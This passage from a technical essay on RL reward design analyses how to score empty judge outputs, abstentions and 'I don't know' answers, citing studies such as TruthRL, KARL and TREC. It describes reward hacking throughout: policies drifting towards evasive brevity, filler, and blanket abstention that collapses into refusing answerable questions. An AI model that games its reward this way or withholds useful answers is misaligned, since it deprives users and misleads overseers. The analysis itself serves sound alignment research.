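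The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. When the word had no effect, an explanation that said almost nothing earned the maximum reward. The researchers suspected that this would encourage brevity, so they tracked the length of the explanations. The explanations did become shorter, and those that left out the inserted word shortened the most. The researchers count leaving the word out as a prediction that it had no influence. They call this strategy "risk-averse" because a short explanation is less likely to mention the word by mistake.

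However, the researchers had balanced the data so that the inserted text changed the answer in half of the samples. A model that never mentioned the text would earn an average reward of 0.5. If the text had changed the answer in only 10% of samples, the same model would have averaged 0.9.

They also measured the correlation between whether the inserted text influenced the answer and whether it appeared in the explanation. A model that never mentions the inserted text scores zero, and so does one that always mentions it. After training with randomly inserted words, the correlation rose from close to zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The models had therefore become more selective as well as briefer. They also checked whether the models were copying chunks of the question to be sure of mentioning the right word, and found no significant increase in copying.

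The researchers recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and did not update these records as training changed the model, so part of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old records. They also acknowledge that shorter explanations may leave out context that a human overseer would want, and they did not ask people to rate the explanations. Still, the rise in correlation is good evidence against simple evasion, and a drop in length alone would not have established evasion. Rewards that permit brevity also do not always produce it, since in one study of factual answers a reward for precision alone did not reduce the amount of detail.

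This case is the least like an empty list of differences. The reward checks one explanation against a recorded fact about the model's behaviour. Because the data is balanced, an empty explanation is wrong half the time, whereas two empty answers are never wrong under the swimmers' reward with c = 1.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same policy several times, with the same prompts and judge, and changes only c, the reward for an empty list. One run could set c to 1, another to 0, and a third to the average reward of the scored samples. The runs could then be compared on how often the policy produced empty lists and how useful its answers were.

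The three formulas in *Trust Your Critic* come closest. As the reward for an unchanged picture fell from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0, the score for following instructions rose from 0.94 to 6.78 to 8.25. But the formulas also changed the reward for every imperfect edit. The clumsy edit described earlier earned 0.375, 0.35 and 0.20. The improvement may come as much from these changes as from the lower reward for copying.

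Research on detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements in a model's output, may contain a closer test. A model that marks false passages should return an empty list when a text has none, so the designer of its reward must decide how much to give a correct empty list. *SOPO* (2026) cites one such system, RL4HS, which uses class-aware policy optimization. If that method treats texts with and without errors differently, its results could show how much the reward for an empty list matters.

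## Separate real agreement from missing content and judge error

An empty list could receive a neutral reward instead of the maximum, so that the sample becomes neither more nor less likely. The average reward of the scored samples is one candidate. But when the list is empty because both swimmers got the same full plan, there is a good case for giving the pair the maximum.

A neutral reward could push the policy away from equal treatment. Suppose one pair in a GRPO group treats the swimmers equally, and the other three get rewards of 0.50, 0.60 and 1.00. The pair with 1.00 has only harmless differences, such as the colour of the recommended towels. The average of the three is 0.70, so the equal pair gets 0.70 and an advantage of zero, while the pair with harmless differences gets a positive advantage. Training would then favour adding trivial differences over treating the swimmers alike.

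Real agreement should therefore get a different reward from two blank answers, so the designer needs a way to tell them apart. This is easiest with an answer key.

### An answer key that can also be empty

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) trained a model to check AI agents' actions against user-supplied rules, such as a ban on sending certain documents. The model reads the rules and a record of the agent's actions, writes a short analysis, and lists the rules that the agent broke. In 500 of the 1,000 test examples, the agent broke no rules, so the correct list is empty.

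During training, code compares the model's list P with a reference list G:

F = 2 × (number of rules on both lists) / (length of P + length of G)

If both lists are empty, F is zero over zero, and Feng and colleagues set it to 1. If only one is empty, F is 0. The reward is 1 for an exact match, including two empty lists, and −0.5 for a list that shares nothing with the reference. Missing every violation therefore gets the same reward as inventing one when there are none. Partly correct lists get a reward between −0.5 and 1.

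Giving an empty list full marks is much safer here than in the swimmers' reward, because the policy does not write the reference and can't empty it. Whenever the agent did break a rule, an empty list scores 1.5 less than the correct one.

The output format also requires the model to write the marker "NR", along with an analysis, to report that the agent broke no rules. A blank or unfinished reply receives −1, so a failed reply can't count as a finding of no violations. A judge that lists differences could use a similar marker when it finds none.

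Even with an answer key, a model that is unsure can do better by reporting nothing. Suppose the agent broke one rule with probability v, and the model would name the right rule with probability w if so. Reporting no violation earns 1 − 1.5v on average, and naming a rule earns 1.5vw − 0.5. Reporting nothing is therefore better whenever

v < 1 / (1 + w)

A model that always identifies the right rule should report a violation once one is more likely than not, but a model that identifies the right rule only half the time gets a higher reward by reporting nothing until a violation is 67% likely.

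On its own test set, the largest AdaGuard model missed violations more often than it raised false alarms. Its published precision and recall imply that it missed 89 of the 500 violations and raised false alarms on 16 of the 500 clean records, counting malformed replies as errors. But Feng and colleagues did not test the reward separately from the rest of the training. The model's errors were also more even on a second benchmark, DynaBench, with 67 misses and 59 false alarms.

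### When silence beats most attempts

Two public competitions gave full marks for correctly reporting nothing, and both rewarded silence more than they should have. The first was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search technology. Competing systems watched Twitter and sent notifications about chosen topics, such as opinion polls for the 2016 US election. On some days, which the organisers called silent days, nothing relevant to a topic appeared.

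*The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2016) discusses two ways to score a silent day, when there is nothing to send. One gives a system 1 if it sends nothing and 0 if it sends anything, because people don't want needless notifications. The other gives every system 0, because a user can't know that there was nothing to send and so has no reason to give credit for silence.

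The organisers had human assessors label the tweets, so they knew which days were silent, and a system that sent nothing on any other day scored 0 for that day. Yet under the first method, a system that never sent anything would have scored 0.2471 in 2015, higher than most of the competitors. In 2016 it would have scored 0.2339, higher than 25 of the 41 entries, according to *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016).

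The winning entry scored 0.2698. When Lin and colleagues gave silent days a score of zero, its score dropped to 0.0483, so about 82% of it came from sending nothing on those days. No entry averaged more than 0.06 under this second method, so a system that never sent anything lost very little on days with news. The entry that found the largest share of the relevant material sent 2,906 tweets and ranked fifth from the bottom.

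In 2017 the organisers softened the rule. Systems could send up to ten tweets per topic per day, and each irrelevant tweet on a silent day lowered the score by 0.1 instead of the whole point. Hubert, Moreno and colleagues (2017) entered a very simple system, described in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS*, that sent only the first tweet each day containing all the search terms. It came fourth in the main assessment and second in a separate one that people did on their phones.

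Hubert and colleagues also found a fault in the scoring software for the 2016 competition. It ignored any tweet that the assessors had not labelled, so a system that sent only unlabelled tweets on a silent day was scored as if it had sent nothing. When they rescored each entry as if it were new, the entries rose by an average of 2.1 places. When they gave the software the full set of tweets, the entries instead fell by an average of 0.6 places. Similarly, a malformed reply from a judge can be mistaken for agreement.

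The second competition was the Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS), in which programs outline parts of a tumour on a brain scan. The Dice score measures how well a program's outline matches an expert's. It uses the same formula as F above, but counts voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, instead of rules. One part, the enhancing tumour, is missing in some patients. In the training data that *MRI brain tumor segmentation and uncertainty estimation using 3D-UNet architectures* (2020) describes, it is missing in almost 40% of patients with low-grade tumours. When the expert marks no enhancing tumour, the program scores 1 if it also marks none and 0 if it marks even a single voxel.

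Isensee, Jäger and colleagues won the 2020 challenge, and their paper *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2020) explains how to exploit this rule. If their program found only a small amount of enhancing tumour, it relabelled all of it as dead tissue. They acknowledged that this mislabelled some real enhancing tumour, but said the gains could outweigh the losses.

Suppose a program is 60% sure that a small region is real, and expects a Dice score of 0.5 if it is. Keeping the region scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 on average, and deleting it scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The program therefore scores higher by deleting a region that is probably a tumour. All the versions that Isensee and colleagues compared used the deletion step, so their results don't show how much it helped. *MRI brain tumor segmentation and uncertainty estimation using 3D-UNet architectures* tried the same step but found no size threshold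 that improved its scores.

In both competitions, people exploited the rule or happened to benefit from it, but a policy in training could learn the same behaviour. A trusted reference prevents a policy from earning full marks on every sample by reporting nothing, but an honest attempt may still earn no more, especially if the task is hard or many references are empty. A designer can check this before training by calculating the average reward for a policy that always reports nothing.

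It also helps to record empty cases separately from the score. *MeshMetrics* (2025), a tool for comparing outlines in medical images, gives two empty outlines a perfect score but flags them, because many such pairs can dominate the average. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) excludes them from its average Dice score but gives them a perfect score on a second measure, the distance between outlines. How an empty pair is scored is therefore a convention, and it can differ between measures even within one benchmark.

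### Counting errors without an answer key

Many tasks have no single correct answer to use as a reference. In virtual try-on, for example, a model takes a photo of a person and a picture of a garment and shows the person wearing it. The fabric could fall in many acceptable ways. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, trained an image model for this task with a reward they call implicit error counting.

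The judge, GPT-5-mini, looks for errors in five areas: the garment's shape and position, its colour and pattern, realism, lighting, and whether the rest of the photo is unchanged. It gives each area a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more errors or more severe ones, and adds a short summary rather than a list of every error. The reward is the average of the five scores, which code then rescales within each group of pictures.

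A picture with no errors gets the highest score, but the policy can't easily exploit this by leaving things out, because the judge receives the original photo and the garment, and its instructions count a missing major part of the garment as a catastrophic error. The swimmers' judge has no such fixed reference for what the answers should contain.

The researchers compared this reward with three others. One was a single overall score. Another was a rubric, for which the judge wrote a checklist for each prompt and marked every item pass or fail. The third was explicit error counting, in which the judge wrote out its list of errors and code turned the weighted count into a reward. GPT-5 then counted the errors in the finished pictures, giving more weight to serious ones. Lower is better:

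| Training reward | Errors, garment pictured flat | Errors, garment pictured on a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Single overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Explicit error list | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Implicit counting led to 5–6% fewer errors than the rubric, but only 1–2% fewer than the single overall score. Qwen3.6, a judge from another model family, ranked the three rewards in the same order.

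The rubric also became less stable. Between training steps 40 and 60, the share of checklist items that the judge marked as failed rose from 3% to 15%, while the error count rose only from 5.06 to 5.60. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the pictures may not have worsened enough to explain a fivefold rise in failures. Some of the rise may have come from the checklists or how the judge applied them.

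The explicit error list is the closest of these rewards to the swimmers' penalty reward, and it did no better than no training. After 40 steps, the judge returned an empty list for 24.5% of the pictures and listed as many as 26 errors for others. In the run with implicit counting, no picture was free of errors at that stage. The two runs trained different policies, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of the pictures in the worse run were flawless.

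In one group of eight pictures, the garment was a brown dress with long sheer sleeves. One picture left off the sleeves, but the judge listed no errors and it earned the top reward of 1.000. Another picture included the sleeves but earned 0.874 because the judge listed two smaller faults. An empty error list can therefore result from missing content and judge error at the same time.

Ikezogwo and colleagues addressed this problem when evaluating pictures, though not in a training reward. The judge first lists errors for all the pictures in a group, and code merges them into one pool. The judge then checks every picture against the whole pool. If it lists missing sleeves as an error in one picture, it also checks the others for missing sleeves. In a trial with 25 groups of eight pictures, this method's top choice matched the human favourite 60% of the time, compared with 30% each for the rubric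 and the single overall score.

### How often judges miss a difference

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge detects when an answer changes from right to wrong. They took conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with marking criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, they picked one criterion and had a language model write one answer meant to meet it and another meant to break it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked each answer pass or fail.

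The verdict should have reversed in all 493 pairs, but it did so in only 37.7%. A second test kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. Some of the machine-written answers and criteria may have been faulty, and the judge was a small model from 2024, so a current one would probably do better. Still, code that looked for differences by comparing this judge's verdicts would have missed most of them.

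A stronger judge can also hide differences if the designer asks for scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, so 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores.

The judge could tell most of these tied answers apart when it compared them directly. Landesberg asked the same judge which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed, and the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On pairs where the scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, the judge picked that answer 78.5% of the time. Equal scores are therefore poor evidence of agreement, and a designer who wants to know whether two answers differ should have the judge compare them side by side.

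### A procedure for sorting empty lists

A designer could use these lessons to classify each empty list as "agree", "nothing to compare" or "failed". The following procedure is a proposal, and there seems to be no published test of the whole procedure. The most similar tested method is the pool-and-recheck method for virtual try-on.

1. Before training, decide how many specific shared points a good pair of answers to each prompt should have. For advice on starting to swim, it might be three. For a yes-or-no question, it might be one.
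2. Ask the judge to list the points that the two answers share, with a short quotation from each answer. "It depends on the person" doesn't count, because it gives the reader nothing to act on.
3. Then ask the judge to list the differences, including anything that only one answer mentions. If there are none, the judge must write an explicit marker, as AdaGuard does with "NR".
4. Have code check that the quotations really appear in the answers, remove repeated points and count the rest.
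5. If the list of differences is empty, run the judge again with the two answers in the opposite order.

If the first list contains differences, the pair gets its ordinary reward, such as a/n. If both runs find no differences, the pair is labelled "agree" when both find enough shared points and "nothing to compare" when both find too few. The pair is labelled "failed" if a reply is malformed or contains an invented quotation, or if the two runs contradict each other. Each label can then have its own reward.

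Here is how the procedure would sort three pairs of answers for the swimmers, with a minimum of three shared points:

| The two answers | First run | Run with the order swapped | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same full plan for both | 5 shared points, no differences | 5 shared points, no differences | Agree |
| "It depends, so ask a local instructor" for both | 1 shared point, no differences | 1 shared point, no differences | Nothing to compare |
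| The same plan, but with breathing drills only for the 30-year-old | 4 shared points, no differences | 4 shared points, 1 difference | Failed |

In the first pair, both swimmers get breathing drills, a gentle schedule, advice to see a doctor about any heart trouble, a tip on choosing a pool, and a test for when to try deep water. In the second, the only usable advice is to ask an instructor. In the third, the judge's first run doesn't report the missing drills, but its second run, with the answers in the other order, does. Without the second run, the code would have labelled the pair "agree".

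Asking for shared points first makes the judge look for content before it can report no differences. It also gives the code a count that doesn't depend on the number of differences, which the original reward lacked. The second run is needed only for empty lists, so it adds little computation while they are rare. In the earlier example with ten comparison axes, 11% of pairs would need it, rising to 64% if the policy drifted towards two axes.

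The minimum number of points has to suit the prompt. If someone asks whether beginners should swim alone, two answers of "no, never" agree fully while making only one point. If both prompts ask for help with something dangerous, two brief refusals may be the best possible result, so a rule that demands three points would mislabel them.

The most harmful mistake is to label a pair "agree" when the judge has missed a difference in both runs, because that pair may then get the maximum reward. If a judge misses all the differences in 20% of unequal pairs, and its mistakes in the two runs are independent, it will miss them both times in only 4%. If the rate is 62%, about how often the small judge in the HealthBench test failed to reverse its verdict, it will miss them both times in 39%. The true figures would probably be higher, since a judge is likely to repeat its mistakes. Using a different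 model for the second run might help.

A policy could also learn to pass the count of shared points with stock advice. If every answer tells the swimmer to warm up, wear goggles and drink water, the judge will find three. One defence is to pool the topics from all the pairs in a GRPO group. If other pairs cover breathing drills, the judge can check whether the stock answers leave them out. This fails once every pair has converged on the same stock advice, so a list of topics written before training would be safer.

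Even a correct "agree" label means only that the two answers match, so two identical plans that send both beginners straight into deep water would still receive it.

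## Choose the reward for samples with nothing to compare

The designer must choose a reward, c, for pairs labelled "nothing to compare", or for every empty list if the lists haven't been sorted. The obvious candidates are 1, 0, a midpoint such as 0.5, and a running mean of the scored samples' rewards. The designer can also leave these samples out of training. What the model learns depends on how c compares with q, the average reward when the judge does find differences.

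### The pull has the sign of c − q

For the ratio reward, the average over scored and empty pairs was

expected reward = q + (c − q)·P0

where P0 is the probability of an empty list. If P0 rises by 0.1, the expected reward changes by 0.1·(c − q). When c is above q, the policy gains from anything that makes empty lists more common, whether that is cutting points, hedging or treating people equally. When c is below q, it gains from anything that makes them rarer. When the two are equal, the expected reward is q however often the list is empty.

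The midpoint, c = 0.5, is neutral only for a policy that averages exactly 0.5 when compared. Each time a policy produces an empty pair instead of a scored one, it loses 0.1 on average if its scored pairs average 0.6, but gains 0.2 if they average 0.3.

The table shows the expected ratio reward for answers with ten comparison axes, two and none, again with a 20% chance of a difference on each axis:

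| Average when compared, q | Empty-case reward, c | Ten axes | Two axes | No axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Changing one constant in a reward can reverse which behaviour it favours. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a deliberately flawed reward for a model that answers questions about images. On ambiguous requests, it gives 2.0 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, so refusing scores higher whatever the image contains. A second version gives −0.2 for refusing, and answering scores higher.

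### A midpoint does not stay neutral

If training works, q rises. With c = 0.5, a policy that starts at q = 0.3 has an incentive to produce empty pairs, and the incentive reverses once q passes 0.5. But q may never get that high, because as empty pairs replace scored ones, the policy has fewer comparisons from which to learn fairer treatment.

The value of q also varies between prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for swimming advice, where the policy averages 0.9, and half ask for advice about applying for physically demanding jobs, where it averages 0.3. Setting c = 0.5, which is below the overall average of 0.6, encourages engagement on the swimming prompts but evasion on the job prompts. Any fixed c favours empty answers most strongly on the prompts where the policy treats people least fairly, which are also the prompts where the designer most needs the policy to keep answering.

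With the penalty reward, giving an empty pair 0.5 would punish it severely, because pairs with at least one difference average 0.91 when there are ten axes and q = 0.6. Setting c to 0.91 removes the bonus for blank answers, but no single c is neutral for answers of every length, since cutting the answers from ten axes to two still raises the expected reward slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93.

### Zero punishes agreement

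Because q is never negative, a reward of 0 ensures that the policy never gains from an empty list, but it also penalizes real agreement.

Suppose the policy keeps all ten points but starts treating the two swimmers more alike, so that the chance of a difference on each axis falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The judge now finds no differences in 60% of pairs. With c = 0 and q = 0.6, the expected reward drops from 0.54 to 0.24, even though the policy treats the swimmers more equally.

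In the earlier group, where the other three pairs had rewards of 0.50, 0.60 and 1.00, a reward of 0 would give the identical pair an advantage of −1.47, while the pair with only harmless differences would get +1.33. The policy can raise an identical pair from the lowest reward to the highest by adding one trivial difference that the judge will accept, and GRPO would quickly reinforce that change.

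There seems to be no published run in which a policy invents differences for this reason, but padding is common under other rewards for content. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines FactGRPO, a reward that depends on the number of supported claims in an answer. A true claim that doesn't address the question earns as much as a relevant one, so adding such filler raises the reward. For every method tested that gives long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler.

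*ConRub-Med* (2026) compares two ways of marking medical answers against a list of criteria. One only gives credit, and the other also deducts marks for incorrect content. Training with credit alone produced higher rewards (0.78–0.80, against 0.75) but a lower average score on medical tests (49.3, against 51.5). This is probably because a longer answer can address more criteria, even if some of what it adds is wrong. The model trained with deductions also wrote the shortest answers.

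A reward of 0 is easier to defend once real agreement has its own label and a reward of 1. The 0 then applies mainly to pairs of blank or evasive outputs, though it would still penalise pairs of brief refusals when refusing was right.

Sorting errors also affect the choice of c. If the judge wrongly labels 10% of blank pairs "agree", those pairs get 1 and the rest get c, so a blank pair earns 0.1 + 0.9c on average. For a policy with q = 0.6, setting c to 0.6 gives blank pairs an average of 0.64, which is still a small advantage. Lowering c to about 0.56 removes it.

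### A running mean, or no reward

A running mean of the scored samples follows q as training changes it, which a fixed number can't do. But a mean over all prompts has the same problem with hard prompts as a midpoint does, and the problem can reinforce itself.

With the swimming and job prompts, the mean of the scored samples starts at 0.6, so the policy gains 0.3 by giving an empty answer to a job prompt. As it gives more empty answers, fewer low scores enter the mean, which rises to 0.70 when half the job answers are empty and 0.90 when all of them are. An empty answer to a job prompt then earns three times as much reward as an honest attempt.

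Computing a separate mean for each prompt avoids this. The job prompts get c = 0.3, the swimming prompts get c = 0.9, and empty samples have no advantage on either. But the mean is noisy when a prompt has only a few samples, and it is undefined when all of them are empty.

Giving no reward also removes the direct incentive, because the sample has no effect on the update. The code has to exclude the sample explicitly, because leaving its reward at the initial value of 0 is the same as setting c = 0, with all the faults described above.

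Neither option encourages the policy to write more. If short answers earn a higher q, the policy can still gain by shortening its answers until just before the list becomes empty.

### The reward for "I don't know"

Designers face a similar choice when they train a model to answer factual questions. The model can abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", and the designer must decide what reward to give for abstaining.

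In 1970, long before language models, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should decline to decide. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states his rule in modern terms. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a correct one and k for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its most likely category has a probability of 1 − k or less. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is 0.2, so the classifier should decide only if it is more than 80% sure.

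In terms of rewards, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns c = 1 − k. Abstaining gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being correct is below c. This is the same rule as for empty comparisons, with the chance of a correct answer in place of q.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Training a policy doesn't require them, because the policy adapts to the rewards it receives. For the same reason, a designer who sets those rewards can create a threshold for abstaining without intending to.

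In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that admits it is unsure. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, then giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50% and 9 points when t is 90%. (For 75% the paper lists 2, but the formula gives 3.) They propose this scoring for tests, but several groups have trained models with rewards of this form.

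### What happens when the abstention reward changes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. They gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining earns more on average when the chance of being correct is below 50%. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When they gave abstentions −1 as well, correct answers reached 60.3%, but the model almost stopped abstaining and got 39.5% wrong.

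They also changed the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two rewards fixed. This is the closest published experiment to the missing one on c, although it tests declared abstentions rather than empty comparisons. The truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being correct | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
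|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

As the rule predicts, a higher reward produced more abstentions. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best setting, but this follows partly from their score, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counts as half a point, the +0.5 setting scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right constant therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user.

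A reward of 0 is neutral only for a model that is right half the time. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same three rewards to train models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. These were harder because the models had no documents to consult. The next table combines their results with those of Wei and colleagues. The third column is the share of attempted questions that the model got right before training, calculated from the published figures.

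| Model | Questions | Right when it answered, before training | Abstained, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 34% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, no documents (Wei and colleagues) | 39% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions (Gao and colleagues) | 41% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, no documents (Wei and colleagues) | 47% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 53% | 24% |
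| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, with documents (Wei and colleagues) | 56% | 32% |

The same constant led to abstention on about a quarter of the questions in one case and more than four fifths in another. The rate depended largely on how well the model did when it answered, although the training set-ups differ and the last two rows are out of order.

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived the sign rule for GRPO itself. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, an expression of uncertainty gets a negative advantage exactly when its reward is below the accuracy of the other replies in the group. They then trained two models on mathematics with fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for saying "uncertain".

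Llama-3.1-8B, which began with an average accuracy of 19% on the test problems, came to answer "uncertain" 100% of the time when trained with either of the two higher rewards. Qwen3-8B, which began at 75%, continued to answer "uncertain" almost 0% of the time with all three rewards. The rule predicts most of this, but a reward of 0.8 should have given Qwen3-8B a slight incentive to abstain. Perhaps it was more accurate on the training problems than on the test problems, or expressed uncertainty so rarely that there was little to reinforce.

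In their results on multiple-choice questions, the same constant reward affected easy and hard prompts differently. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B got 65% right on MMLU-Redux2, a test of general knowledge, and 23% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The published scores imply that, after training with a reward of 0.5, the model declined to answer about 17% of the MMLU-Redux2 questions and 62% of the GPQA-Diamond questions.

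### Collapse into constant abstention

Gao and colleagues describe an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups an abstention gets a positive advantage as long as its reward is higher than a wrong answer's, even if the model could have found the right answer with more attempts. In a run with a batch size of 64, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. All the rewards in each group were then equal, so learning stopped. Empty comparisons could spread in the same way, because an empty pair in a group of poor ones gets a positive advantage if its reward is above their average.

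Setting c too low can also have permanent effects. When Gao and colleagues began with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, the model stopped abstaining. A second stage that rewarded abstention couldn't restore it, because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward. Similarly, if a designer starts with c = 0 and plans to raise it later, the policy might have stopped producing equal pairs by then.

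In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions in which answering everything would lose points on average, and tested it on 500 separate questions that it could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would attempt one of these 500 questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right.

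In a control run, the reward signal was removed from the hard questions in the mixture and the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the silence on the easy ones. The theory also predicts that the average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse because losses from wrong answers disappear, which makes the reward curve look like progress. A larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

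Che and colleagues built the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and their model chose between answering and refusing with its first token. A policy that writes two long answers has no single token that settles such a choice. Their result is still a reason to remove the incentive on each prompt, not just on average. If c is too high for the job prompts, the policy might learn to be vague there and then give vague swimming advice too.

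### Where the analogy ends

A judge can recognise an explicit "I don't know", and the designer can give it its own reward. But an empty list of differences can result from real agreement, evasion or a judge's oversight. A reward based only on that list is the same in all three cases, and no single value is right for all of them.

Abstaining can also be the most useful response when a model's answer would probably be wrong. For this reason, Gao and colleagues vary the reward by question, giving abstention +1 when none of the sampled replies is correct and −1 when at least one is. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a sliding version, 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Copying this for the swimmers would be a mistake, because it would give empty answers the highest reward on the prompts where the policy treats people least fairly, and a person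 who wants to learn to swim gains nothing from a vague reply.

The last difference is that answers can be empty to varying degrees, whereas a model either abstains or doesn't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hedging and leaving out details don't fit the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know". A policy can therefore collect much of the reward for abstaining without appearing to abstain. *TRACE* (2026) reports this problem in a model trained to handle manipulative conversations. A substantive answer risked a poor score for harm, while a short, non-committal one avoided that risk and kept partial credit. Unless the reward also depended on length, the policy drifted towards answers that conveyed almost nothing.

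A policy can even stop answering while writing more. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The share of replies with a properly marked answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop was learned, because the longer replies often hit the length limit before reaching the answer. The reward kept rising because it had no category for a missing answer.

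### Options for the empty case

The "uses" in this table follow from the arithmetic and the abstention studies, and apply to the ratio reward.

| Empty-case reward | What it encourages | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty lists, unless the judge already accepts every difference | Pairs labelled "agree" after a check for shared content |
| 0 | Any difference the judge will accept, including trivia; discourages real agreement | Pairs labelled "nothing to compare", if every prompt calls for a substantial answer |
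| Fixed midpoint, 0.5 | Empty lists where q is below 0.5, engagement where it is above | Short runs in which q stays near 0.5 on every kind of prompt |
| Running mean over all prompts | Empty lists on prompts that are harder than average | Prompts of similar difficulty |
| Mean for the same prompt | Neither, if there are enough scored samples for a reliable mean | Unsorted empty lists, or pairs labelled "nothing to compare" |
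| No reward | Neither, if the code really leaves the sample out | Pairs labelled "failed", and prompts with too few scored samples for a mean |

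## Apply the neutral reward in the policy update

GRPO compares each sample only with the rest of its group, so an empty list is neutral if its reward equals the average reward of that group's scored samples. The code can calculate this average exactly.

### One group of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight pairs of answers for the two swimmers. The judge finds differences in six pairs, which receive rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6. The answers in the other two pairs are too vague to compare. The table shows how the treatment of these two empty pairs changes the update. Scaling means dividing by the group's standard deviation.

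| Treatment of the two empty pairs | Group mean | Empty pairs, before scaling | Best scored pair, before scaling | Empty pairs, after scaling | Best scored pair, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +1.46 | +0.49 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.575 | −0.075 | +0.225 | −0.63 | +1.88 |
| c = 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | +0.35 | −1.59 | +1.24 |
| c = 0.6, the mean of the scored pairs | 0.60 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +1.79 |
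| Masked | 0.60 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +1.55 |

With c = 1, the update pushes the policy three times as strongly towards the vague pairs as towards the best of the scored pairs. The vague pairs also distort the updates for the others by raising the group's mean to 0.7, which leaves the pair that earned 0.7 with an advantage of zero. With c = 0, the mean drops to 0.45, so the pair that earned 0.5 gets a positive advantage even though it is less fair than most of the scored pairs.

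If a share e of the group is empty and the scored pairs have a mean of μ, the advantage of an empty pair before scaling is

(1 − e)·(c − μ)

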